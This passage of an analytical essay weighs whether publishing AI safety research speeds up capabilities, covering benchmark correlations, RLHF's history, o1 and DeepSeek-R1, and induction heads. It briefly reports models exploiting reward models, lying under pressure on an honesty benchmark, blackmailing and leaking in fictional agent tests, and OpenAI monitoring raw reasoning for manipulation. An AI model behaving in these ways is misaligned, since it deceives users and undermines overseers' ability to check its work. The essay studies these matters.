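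The study found that around half of the safety benchmarks track general ability, and that it was hard to guess in advance which ones would. For example, people make much the same arguments for studying robustness to adversarial text (sentences altered to trick a model) as to jailbreaks, but scores on the two kinds of benchmark correlate with general ability in opposite directions.

### What a restrictor would withhold first

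Ren and colleagues recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report capabilities correlations and look for tests that don't track capabilities. They do not recommend withholding research, but someone could turn their 40% line into a publication rule that holds back work in every area above it. The rule would restrict scalable oversight first, then truthfulness, knowledge of ethics and alignment with human preferences, along with the older kind of robustness work. Research on jailbreaks, bias, sycophancy and the removal of hazardous knowledge would stay public.

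Among this report's three agendas, RLHF would be the most exposed to publication restrictions, since the preference benchmarks measure what it trains models to do. The researchers left out interpretability, along with work on detecting anomalies and hidden backdoors, because these areas had no well-established benchmarks.

Elicitation has no benchmark of its own either. The closest is probably WMDP, since testers who look for dangerous abilities want to know how much hazardous knowledge they can get out of a model. The rule would work badly here. WMDP's correlation with capabilities is negative only because the researchers reversed the scores. Papers on extracting hazardous knowledge and papers on removing it would fall in the same area, so the rule would let both through.

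Calibration would be at the top or near the bottom of the list, depending on the metric. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score adds a second term, which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

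Lower is better. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and reports 60% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model answers 90% correctly but always claims to be certain. It is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is much better. Ranking models by Brier score therefore comes close to ranking them by accuracy, which explains the 95.5%. (For calibration the researchers used accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in place of the capabilities score.)

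### Why a correlation is weak evidence of spillover

Suppose the weak model had originally reported 90% confidence, for a Brier score of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. A newly published method trains it to report 60% instead, which improves the score to 0.24 without making the model answer more questions correctly. The method has little or no spillover, although it improved a score that has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work well for comparing methods on a single model, but object to using it to compare different models.

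Every figure in the table is a correlation across models, which shows how a safety score changes as developers build larger and better models. It doesn't measure spillover, the effect that publishing a safety method has on general ability. To measure that, a researcher would have to apply the method to one model, test its general ability before and after, and then find out whether other developers adopted the method. The data include none of this. Scalable oversight may well have large spillover, because a way of supervising hard work is also a way of training models to do it. The 88.8% for QuALITY doesn't establish this, since it would be just as high if nobody had done any oversight research.

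A method can also have large capabilities spillover while its benchmark shows none. Developers use RLHF to train refusals, for example, but they could use the same training procedure from a paper on refusals to build a more useful product. Somebody who looked up the jailbreak benchmarks would find negative correlations with capabilities and might conclude that the paper was harmless.

Ren and colleagues make one argument that bears on the loss from withholding, though the figures are even less informative about it. If a safety property closely follows general ability, it will probably improve as models get better, so researchers may do more good by working on problems that larger models won't solve. By the same reasoning, withholding a result about such a property does little harm, because most of the improvement is coming anyway. Secrecy would then do the least damage in the areas that a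 restrictor would pick first. That would count against the proportionality argument, or at least against using it to predict large losses.

Scores on alignment benchmarks rise with scale, but people who work on alignment worry mostly about rare and serious failures, such as a capable system pursuing a goal its developers never intended. The paper points out that if such failures persist in more capable models, the present alignment benchmarks are not capturing them. Withholding a result about those failures could be a serious loss even if every model scored perfectly on MT-Bench. The argument that secrecy loses little is therefore reasonable for polite, helpful conversation, but it does not apply to the problems that made people want alignment research.

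### Newer models and other benchmarks

The chat models in the study all date from 2024 or earlier and have weights that anyone can download. When the researchers added OpenAI's GPT-4o in a side calculation, it scored clearly higher than the others. The full procedure combines many tests into a capabilities score and calculates a correlation with that score for each safety area. No published study appears to have repeated all of it on models from 2025 and 2026, though several have done parts of it.

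The largest is by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks, dropping those on which the best models barely beat the middling ones and those that mostly rewarded the right answer format. They then checked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank the models in the same order. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another, in line with the 2024 results. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with ability was strongly negative. The findings held separately for the 27 models from before October 2024 and the 26 later ones. This is good evidence that the general pattern survives in newer models, but the study has no capabilities score and so gives no figures comparable with those from 2024.

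It also shows that a benchmark's format for collecting and marking answers predicted which other benchmarks it would agree with more accurately than the concept it was supposed to measure. A multiple-choice test of refusal behaved like other multiple-choice tests and unlike refusal tests marked by a language model. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, which requires no gain in ability and may make the product worse.

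In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. They measured ability with just two tests, MMLU and GPQA. The 2024 study had classed GPQA's science questions as a safety benchmark, so their use here as a measure of ability rather supports that paper's complaint. Ability correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks. Among 21 models, it correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, meaning that more capable models tended to behave worse. With 40 models, that correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between ability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41, whereas all three jailbreak figures from 2024 were negative. Neither change is firmly established, because the uncertainty is wide.

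Small sets of models can mislead more seriously than that. Early in the project, with seven models, the researchers found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the safety benchmarks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models it was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, about a quarter showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 2024 study had a larger set of 26 chat models, but many came from the same few families, so they aren't 26 independent observations. Wang and colleagues also found that models of similar ability differed in safety depending on who made them. How a company trains its models evidently affects their safety, and a correlation across all companies hides this.

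*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous abilities when given the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena. It treats the rating as a measure of general ability. Chatbot Arena is thus another benchmark that was classed as "alignment" in 2024 and later used to measure capabilities. The figure is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

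Honesty research provides the clearest evidence that the choice of benchmark can decide whether a safety area appears to track capabilities. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, so a model that knows more facts does better. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge. It pressures a model to make a false statement about a fact, asks about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes, and counts a lie when the two answers conflict. Across 27 models, training computation correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and at −59.9% with honesty. TruthfulQA scores had earlier correlated with training computation at 83.1%. Someone who restricts research that tracks capabilities would therefore withhold honesty research if they measured it with TruthfulQA, but publish it if they used MASK.

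The areas with low correlations don't form a natural group either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data and code to compare nine safety benchmarks with low capabilities correlations. Many of them hardly correlated with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests. A low capabilities correlation means that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, but what it measures may differ from one benchmark to the next. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

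### From a measurement to a funding rule

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes using the capabilities correlation to decide which research gets funded. Companies racing to build AGI would share computing power and data through a voluntary go-between. It would charge them a fee equal to the extra risk their cooperation creates (a Pigouvian tax) and spend the proceeds on alignment research. Since some of that research would also speed up capabilities, the go-between would fund only projects whose measured correlation, "according to Ren et al.", stays at or below a threshold.

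The threshold comes from a model of the race. Let ρ now stand for the fraction of the money that leaks into capabilities. Safety research can win the race only if

τΓα × (1 − ρ) > L*κ × ρ

On the left, α is the safety progress that a unit of money buys, τ is the time a company spends on safety research before release, and Γ reflects how far the leading company is from releasing. On the right, κ is how much leaked money speeds up capabilities, and L* is the safety progress still needed. Rearranging gives the critical value

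ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L*κ)

For example, if τΓα = 3 and L*κ = 2, the critical value is 0.6. If half of the money leaks, the two sides are 1.5 and 1, so a large enough fund can win. If 70% leaks, they are 0.9 and 1.4, and extra money no longer helps because it speeds up the race more than it speeds up safety. In a stricter version of the model, if any money leaks at all, a sufficiently large fund eventually makes things worse.

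The mathematics requires the share of a project's money that leaks. Ren and colleagues measured a correlation, between −1 and 1, that describes how a benchmark ranks many models, not how much of a project's money leaks. MT-Bench's 78.7% therefore does not mean that 79 cents of every dollar spent on preference research go to capabilities. Kapelko also suggests taking κ from Ren and colleagues' figures for capabilities spillover "per dollar of interpretability research", but their paper contains no such figures and does not cover interpretability.

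Applying the rule would require choosing a benchmark to represent each project, and applicants would have an obvious reason to choose one with a low correlation with capabilities. A calibration project could report RMS error instead of the Brier score, and an honesty project could use MASK instead of TruthfulQA, without changing the research. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing. They also describe how early research on image recognition in poor conditions used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work returned to metrics that didn't.

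Kapelko concedes that some leakage can't be removed and that, as of 2026, there is no agreed criterion for judging which interpretability work favours safety. The defence is that funders today mostly don't measure leakage, so even a weak filter would do no worse, but this holds only if the filter's mistakes are harmless. If it cut off funding for work on supervising very capable systems because QuALITY is an ability test, alignment research could be worse off than with no filter. The filter also could not score interpretability projects, so the go-between would have to exempt all interpretability work or refuse to fund it. A publication rule based on the same score would force the same choice.

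## The record of reinforcement learning from human feedback

People have debated the spillover from RLHF in more detail than that of any other agenda, and some have quantified it. Its developers pursued it for alignment and published it from the start. It then became part of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In 2024 OpenAI kept a related training method private, and a competitor published something similar within months, which gives a rough indication of how long such a secret lasts.

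### How the method works

In reinforcement learning, a system called a policy acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed learning the reward from people's judgements. The paper linked the difficulty of writing a reward formula to misalignment, since a system that maximises a badly chosen formula may do things its designers never wanted.

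Their method runs three processes at once:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Further training adjusts the reward model so that its scores agree with the person's choices.

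The third process needs a rule that turns scores into predicted choices. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model assigns to clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. If the person chooses A, the reward model's penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, the penalty is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Only the difference between the scores matters, much as in chess ratings, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

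On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. A typical Atari experiment cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

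The paper also reported that the method could fail when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of what people wanted, and the policy exploited the gap. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced very long rallies.

Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and said that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. They claimed credit for making that approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

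### InstructGPT

OpenAI researchers next applied the method to language models, first to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. They built InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which predicts the next word on a web page and often doesn't do what the user asked.

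The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so contractors could supply many judgements with little work. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings with the 2017 formula, except that they gave each response a single score instead of summing scores over a clip. Finally, they trained the imitation model to earn high scores on another 31,000 prompts, with a penalty for diverging too far from its original behaviour, which made it harder for the model to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

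Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The test prompts came from customers already using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar with prompts written for GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data also had similar preferences.

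InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% less toxic text when told to be respectful, but showed no improvement on tests of social bias. It usually did what the user asked even when that could cause harm, and it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size when told to be as biased as possible.

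These experiments come closer to measuring spillover than a capabilities correlation does, because the researchers tested one model before and after applying the method. The model got worse on several public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. Training on human preferences mostly didn't make this model more capable, though someone might expect it to from MT-Bench's 78.7% correlation with general ability.

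RLHF still had spillover under the definition in the first section. The model became better at customers' tasks, and a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters is much cheaper to run. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. One early reader wrote in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* that even researchers interested purely in capabilities should pay attention.

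### The dispute over how much RLHF sped up AI

In 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it raised OpenAI's value and started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. When UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

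The two figures measure different things, because Christiano was estimating the effect of one person's work over four years and Habryka was estimating the effect of a product. Their positions moved closer during the argument. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of $10 billion on a base that large. Christiano thought releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka thought it was about eight to sixteen weeks, because the new money would go to companies trying to build AGI and a race would make regulation harder.

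Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success RLHF explained. Christiano thought OpenAI could have got nearly the same product by training a model to imitate good conversations. Habryka thought imitation gave much less control, especially over the embarrassing answers that had caused earlier chatbots to fail.

Raters preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only by imitation, and 85% of the time to the original GPT-3. The preference formula converts these win rates into score differences of about 1.0 and 1.7. If the formula holds across these comparisons, reinforcement learning contributed roughly three fifths of the improvement and imitation the rest. That is a larger share than "nearly as well" suggests, though a company without RLHF would probably have put more effort into collecting good examples to imitate.

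ChatGPT is harder to judge. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's developers, said that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not substantially different from InstructGPT's, but that it was more accessible and usable. His colleague Liam Fedus said that adding conversational data had a big positive effect. These remarks support Christiano's view that ChatGPT became popular because it was free, easy to use and trained for conversation.

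Habryka's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. He suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as a sign that imitation training alone would not produce a chatbot a company could sell. Others in the discussion thought instead that Microsoft had done the imitation training badly.

The second disagreement was over who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought somebody would have done it once it mattered commercially. He pointed to Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Schulman also led the development of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in InstructGPT. The earlier papers by Akrour and others also support Christiano, because they made the basic idea public before alignment researchers scaled it up.

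Habryka replied that more than a year had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any other capabilities-focused company setting up RLHF, except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. The gap was actually more than two years. DeepMind also worked on RLHF, but some of its staff had co-written the 2017 paper. The few organisations using the method before ChatGPT therefore mostly belonged to one network of people, so their use of it is poor evidence that an independent group was about to find it. The slow uptake also counts against Beren's comparison of capabilities research to an efficient market, since a published method with enormous commercial value attracted few users for five years.

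A likely reason is that language models weren't yet good enough for RLHF to be worth much. In that case the method would have become more attractive as models grew, and others would have adopted it perhaps a year or two later. Christiano suggested asking how much spending ChatGPT moved forward and by how long. If half of Habryka's $10 billion was due to RLHF and rivals would have produced something similar a year later, RLHF brought $5 billion of spending forward by a year, which is a much smaller effect than creating $5 billion of new spending.

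RLHF may also have encouraged the building of larger language models, an effect that neither estimate clearly includes. Dario Amodei, who worked on the 2017 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, has said that OpenAI scaled up its language models because the existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Another co-founder added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI trends. Christiano thought that the best argument against his group's work was its part in training language models, and that RLHF itself was less of a problem. If Amodei is right, RLHF is hard to separate from that training, because larger models were built partly to test an alignment method.

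Secrecy would have prevented little of this. OpenAI scaled up its own models and built ChatGPT with its own method, so it could have done both without publishing anything about RLHF. Few other companies tried to copy the method before ChatGPT, when the papers were public but the method's commercial value wasn't obvious. After ChatGPT, they had a reason to copy it and a detailed description of how to do so. A publication restriction would therefore have mainly affected the later part of the spillover, by slowing rivals as they caught up.

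### What outsiders built on the published method

The 2017 experiments were cheap enough for a university group to repeat, and outside researchers built on them. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for comparing methods of learning from preferences, starts from the 2017 reward model and raises the problem of teachers whose choices are not fully rational. This matters for alignment because a system that learns from people also learns from their mistakes. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the 2017 paper in allowing people to compare whole sequences of behaviour, but its preference formula uses the policy's probability of producing each sequence in place of the reward model's scores.

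If OpenAI and DeepMind had withheld the 2017 paper, these researchers would still have had Akrour's work and other papers on learning from preferences, but not the evidence that the idea worked at scale. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. Somebody else would probably have corrected that belief eventually, but it had kept people away from the subject for years.

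Ouyang and colleagues also described RLHF as a building block for proposals to align systems more capable than people. In one such proposal, debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges which is right. Christiano gave this role as his main reason for working on RLHF, though he admitted that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. An embargo of two or three years on the 2017 paper might therefore have set this line of work back less than its advocates would have expected at the time. The organisations best placed to pursue it, OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic, already knew the method, and companies reportedly keep some of their more recent research on supervising advanced AI unpublished.

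Critics of RLHF also depended on publication. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) examines how OpenAI produced InstructGPT's human feedback, using details that Ouyang and colleagues had disclosed, such as the team of 40 contractors, the firms that supplied them and the limit of 200 prompts per customer. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, that most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that usually only one contractor judged each comparison.

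Other groups could have rediscovered the training method, but not these facts about what one company did. Without the paper, people asking whose preferences InstructGPT had learned would have had to rely on leaks or guesses. A technique therefore probably keeps a larger share of its benefit under secrecy than information about a particular system does.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use this reasoning productively, and that its performance kept improving with more training and more time to think. OpenAI did not explain how it calculated the reward or what data it trained the model on. It also showed users a summary in place of the raw reasoning.

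OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which would work only if training had not taught the model to make that text look acceptable. It didn't want users to see unfiltered reasoning. It also cited "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, a software developer took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training on the reasoning, and was unhappy with the decision.

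The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*), 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek let anyone download the model and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, but without human judges or a learned reward model. A program rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, code that passed its tests, and use of the required format. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because models tend to find ways to exploit one during long training.

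DeepSeek's algorithm, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem 16 times. It then scores every attempt against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the format reward). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so after normalization correct attempts score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

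The final R1 model went through several more rounds of training. These are its results next to those in OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH, mathematics | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 92.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces rating, programming | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |

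R1 and o1 performed about equally overall, with R1 ahead in mathematics and o1 ahead in science. The companies ran their own tests, so small differences mean little, and the programming ratings depend on how each company simulated the contests. On the day OpenAI announced o1, it let users try only o1-preview, which R1 clearly beat on three of the five tests.

The similar scores do not prove that the two companies used the same method. OpenAI had said only that it trained the chain of reasoning with reinforcement learning, and R1 fits that description. Outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether OpenAI had also used other techniques, such as learned reward models or human-written reasoning.

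OpenAI and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. O'Brien and Chan (2025), in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, reported that neither had disclosed specific evidence. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but said it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of that training. If those answers helped, some of the abilities of OpenAI's models reached DeepSeek through ordinary web pages, even though OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning.

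The 130 days are the time between two announcements, and DeepSeek had started its work before the first. It had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1. OpenAI may have had its method long before announcing it. A competitor starting from nothing would probably have needed more than 130 days to rediscover the method, though the announcement would have helped by showing that the approach worked and kept improving with scale.

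The 130-day figure is a better estimate of how long outside researchers waited once they knew what they were missing. If a method is useful for six years and the public gets an equivalent after 130 days, about 94% of its useful life remains, compared with the 5/6 assumed for RLHF-like work in the invented example. This supports the view that secrecy delays commercially valuable training methods only briefly.

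One case is weak evidence for a general rate of rediscovery, and this one is favourable to rediscovery because DeepSeek chose to publish, which rival developers often don't do. Amodei confirmed around the same time that Anthropic was also developing reasoning models internally, but his statement gave outsiders no method to study.

DeepSeek also benefited from methods that others had published. GRPO simplifies PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, and DeepSeek cites the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues for the standard way of training a language model with PPO. If OpenAI had kept PPO and InstructGPT secret as well, DeepSeek would have had more to work out for itself. How quickly others recovered one hidden method is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if companies hid most of them.

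DeepSeek reproduced o1's abilities without adopting OpenAI's precaution of keeping safety training off the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI had said publicly that it could not train rules of conduct into that reasoning if it wanted to monitor it later. DeepSeek's safety training scored the entire response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI had found that teaching o1-preview to reason about safety rules made it much harder to jailbreak. On one demanding test, o1-preview scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o.

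Developers who rediscover an unpublished method may therefore gain the capability first and the safety benefit later, or never. But OpenAI had published its reason for not training o1's raw reasoning, so secrecy doesn't explain why DeepSeek trained R1's. Because R1's reasoning was visible and outside researchers could run and modify the model, they could study how reasoning models behave in general in ways that o1 didn't allow. They could not use R1 to find out whether o1's hidden reasoning was honest.

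### Preference training since R1

Training on preferences continued after R1 showed how far automatic checking could go. A program can check a sum but can't judge an essay's quality, so DeepSeek brought back a reward model for general requests in the last round of R1's training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, explains that DeepSeek could do this only after the earlier rounds had given the model solid reasoning skills.

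People did much less of the work in this version of the method. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of responses. V3 judged each pair four times, in random order to avoid favouring whichever response came first. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, about 66,000. It trained a separate reward model for safety on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

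The results of this last round resemble InstructGPT's. R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers people would prefer, and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a similar test. Its scores on MMLU (91.0 to 90.8) and GPQA (71.2 to 71.5) barely changed. Its programming rating rose a good deal, but the same round also included automatically checked programming problems, so the preference training may not have contributed to that increase.

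Publishing R1 had a large effect on other researchers. One told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, peer review revealed the basis of DeepSeek's training approach, and the company posted a much longer version of its paper in January 2026.

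The longer version reports that DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward model, as the Pong player had done in 2017. Anyone who relies on preference training to make a model safe needs to know when it stops working, and a rival company gains little from the warning beyond avoiding the same mistake.

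## The record of interpretability used to improve models

Interpretability has contributed to at least one language model design that needs less compute, though it has produced nothing comparable to ChatGPT. Anthropic published a finding in March 2022, and researchers at Stanford had built on it by December. Because both groups published their work, readers can estimate how much of the gain came from interpretability.

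### Induction heads

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information to each token from relevant earlier ones. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability that the next word is "sat".

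An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to every token a record of the token before it, so the word "sat" carries the information that it came after "cat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head searches for earlier tokens that followed "cat", finds "sat" and makes the model more likely to output it. Because the rule works for any pair of tokens, the researchers could identify induction heads by showing a model the same random sequence twice. The model could not have memorised that sequence during training.

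"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads may be behind most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text and to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The researchers measured this ability as the model's prediction error on the 500th token minus its error on the 50th. Across 34 transformers, most of it appeared during a short phase early in training, just as the induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of in-context learning shifted too. Switching the heads off greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but for large models the researchers had only correlations.

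Later work has extended the causal evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance after every induction head was switched off. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

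Olsson and colleagues had safety reasons for the work, and their paper did not propose a better model. They were concerned that dangerous behaviour might also appear abruptly during training, and that in-context learning makes it harder to predict what a model will do after reading a long text.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so ten times as much text costs about a hundred times as much computing. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary x and updating it with each new token u:

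x_i = A × x_(i−1) + B × u_i

The output at each step is a weighted combination of the summary and the new token. With a fast training algorithm, processing ten times as much text (10,000 tokens instead of 1,000) takes only about 13 times as much computation. In 2022, however, these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tasks to find out why. In the first, the model reads a string of random letters containing a special marker, and when the marker appears again it must produce the letter that followed it the first time. In the second, called associative recall, it reads something like "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and must answer 2. Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning.

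Existing state space models did badly on the first task and imperfectly on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities, storing a token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens in different parts of the text. They designed a layer called H3 to supply both. Like attention, it makes three versions of its input, called Q, K and V, and combines them as

output = Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V)

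Here "shift" and "diagonal" are two state space models. The first holds the last few tokens, and the second can hold a value until the end of the text. When H3 reads the 2 in the example, the shift model still holds the "a" before it, and the first multiplication lets the 2 into the diagonal model's memory. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication outputs the 2. The shift model thus does the same job as the first head in Anthropic's two-head mechanism.

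The table gives accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on ordinary web text for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Layer | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not given |
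| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 narrowed the gap with attention from 3.4 points to 0.4. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the transformer by one point.

Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. The hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,980 tokens a second after a short prompt, compared with a transformer's 1,340. After a prompt three times as long, the hybrid generated 1,240 tokens a second and the transformer 520, so the hybrid was 2.4 times as fast.

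Interpretability helped with quality by showing what earlier state space models couldn't do, but it had little to do with the speed. Any state space model can generate text quickly because it needs only its latest summary of the text, not the whole text. The team also wrote an algorithm, FlashConv, that made training fast on graphics chips.

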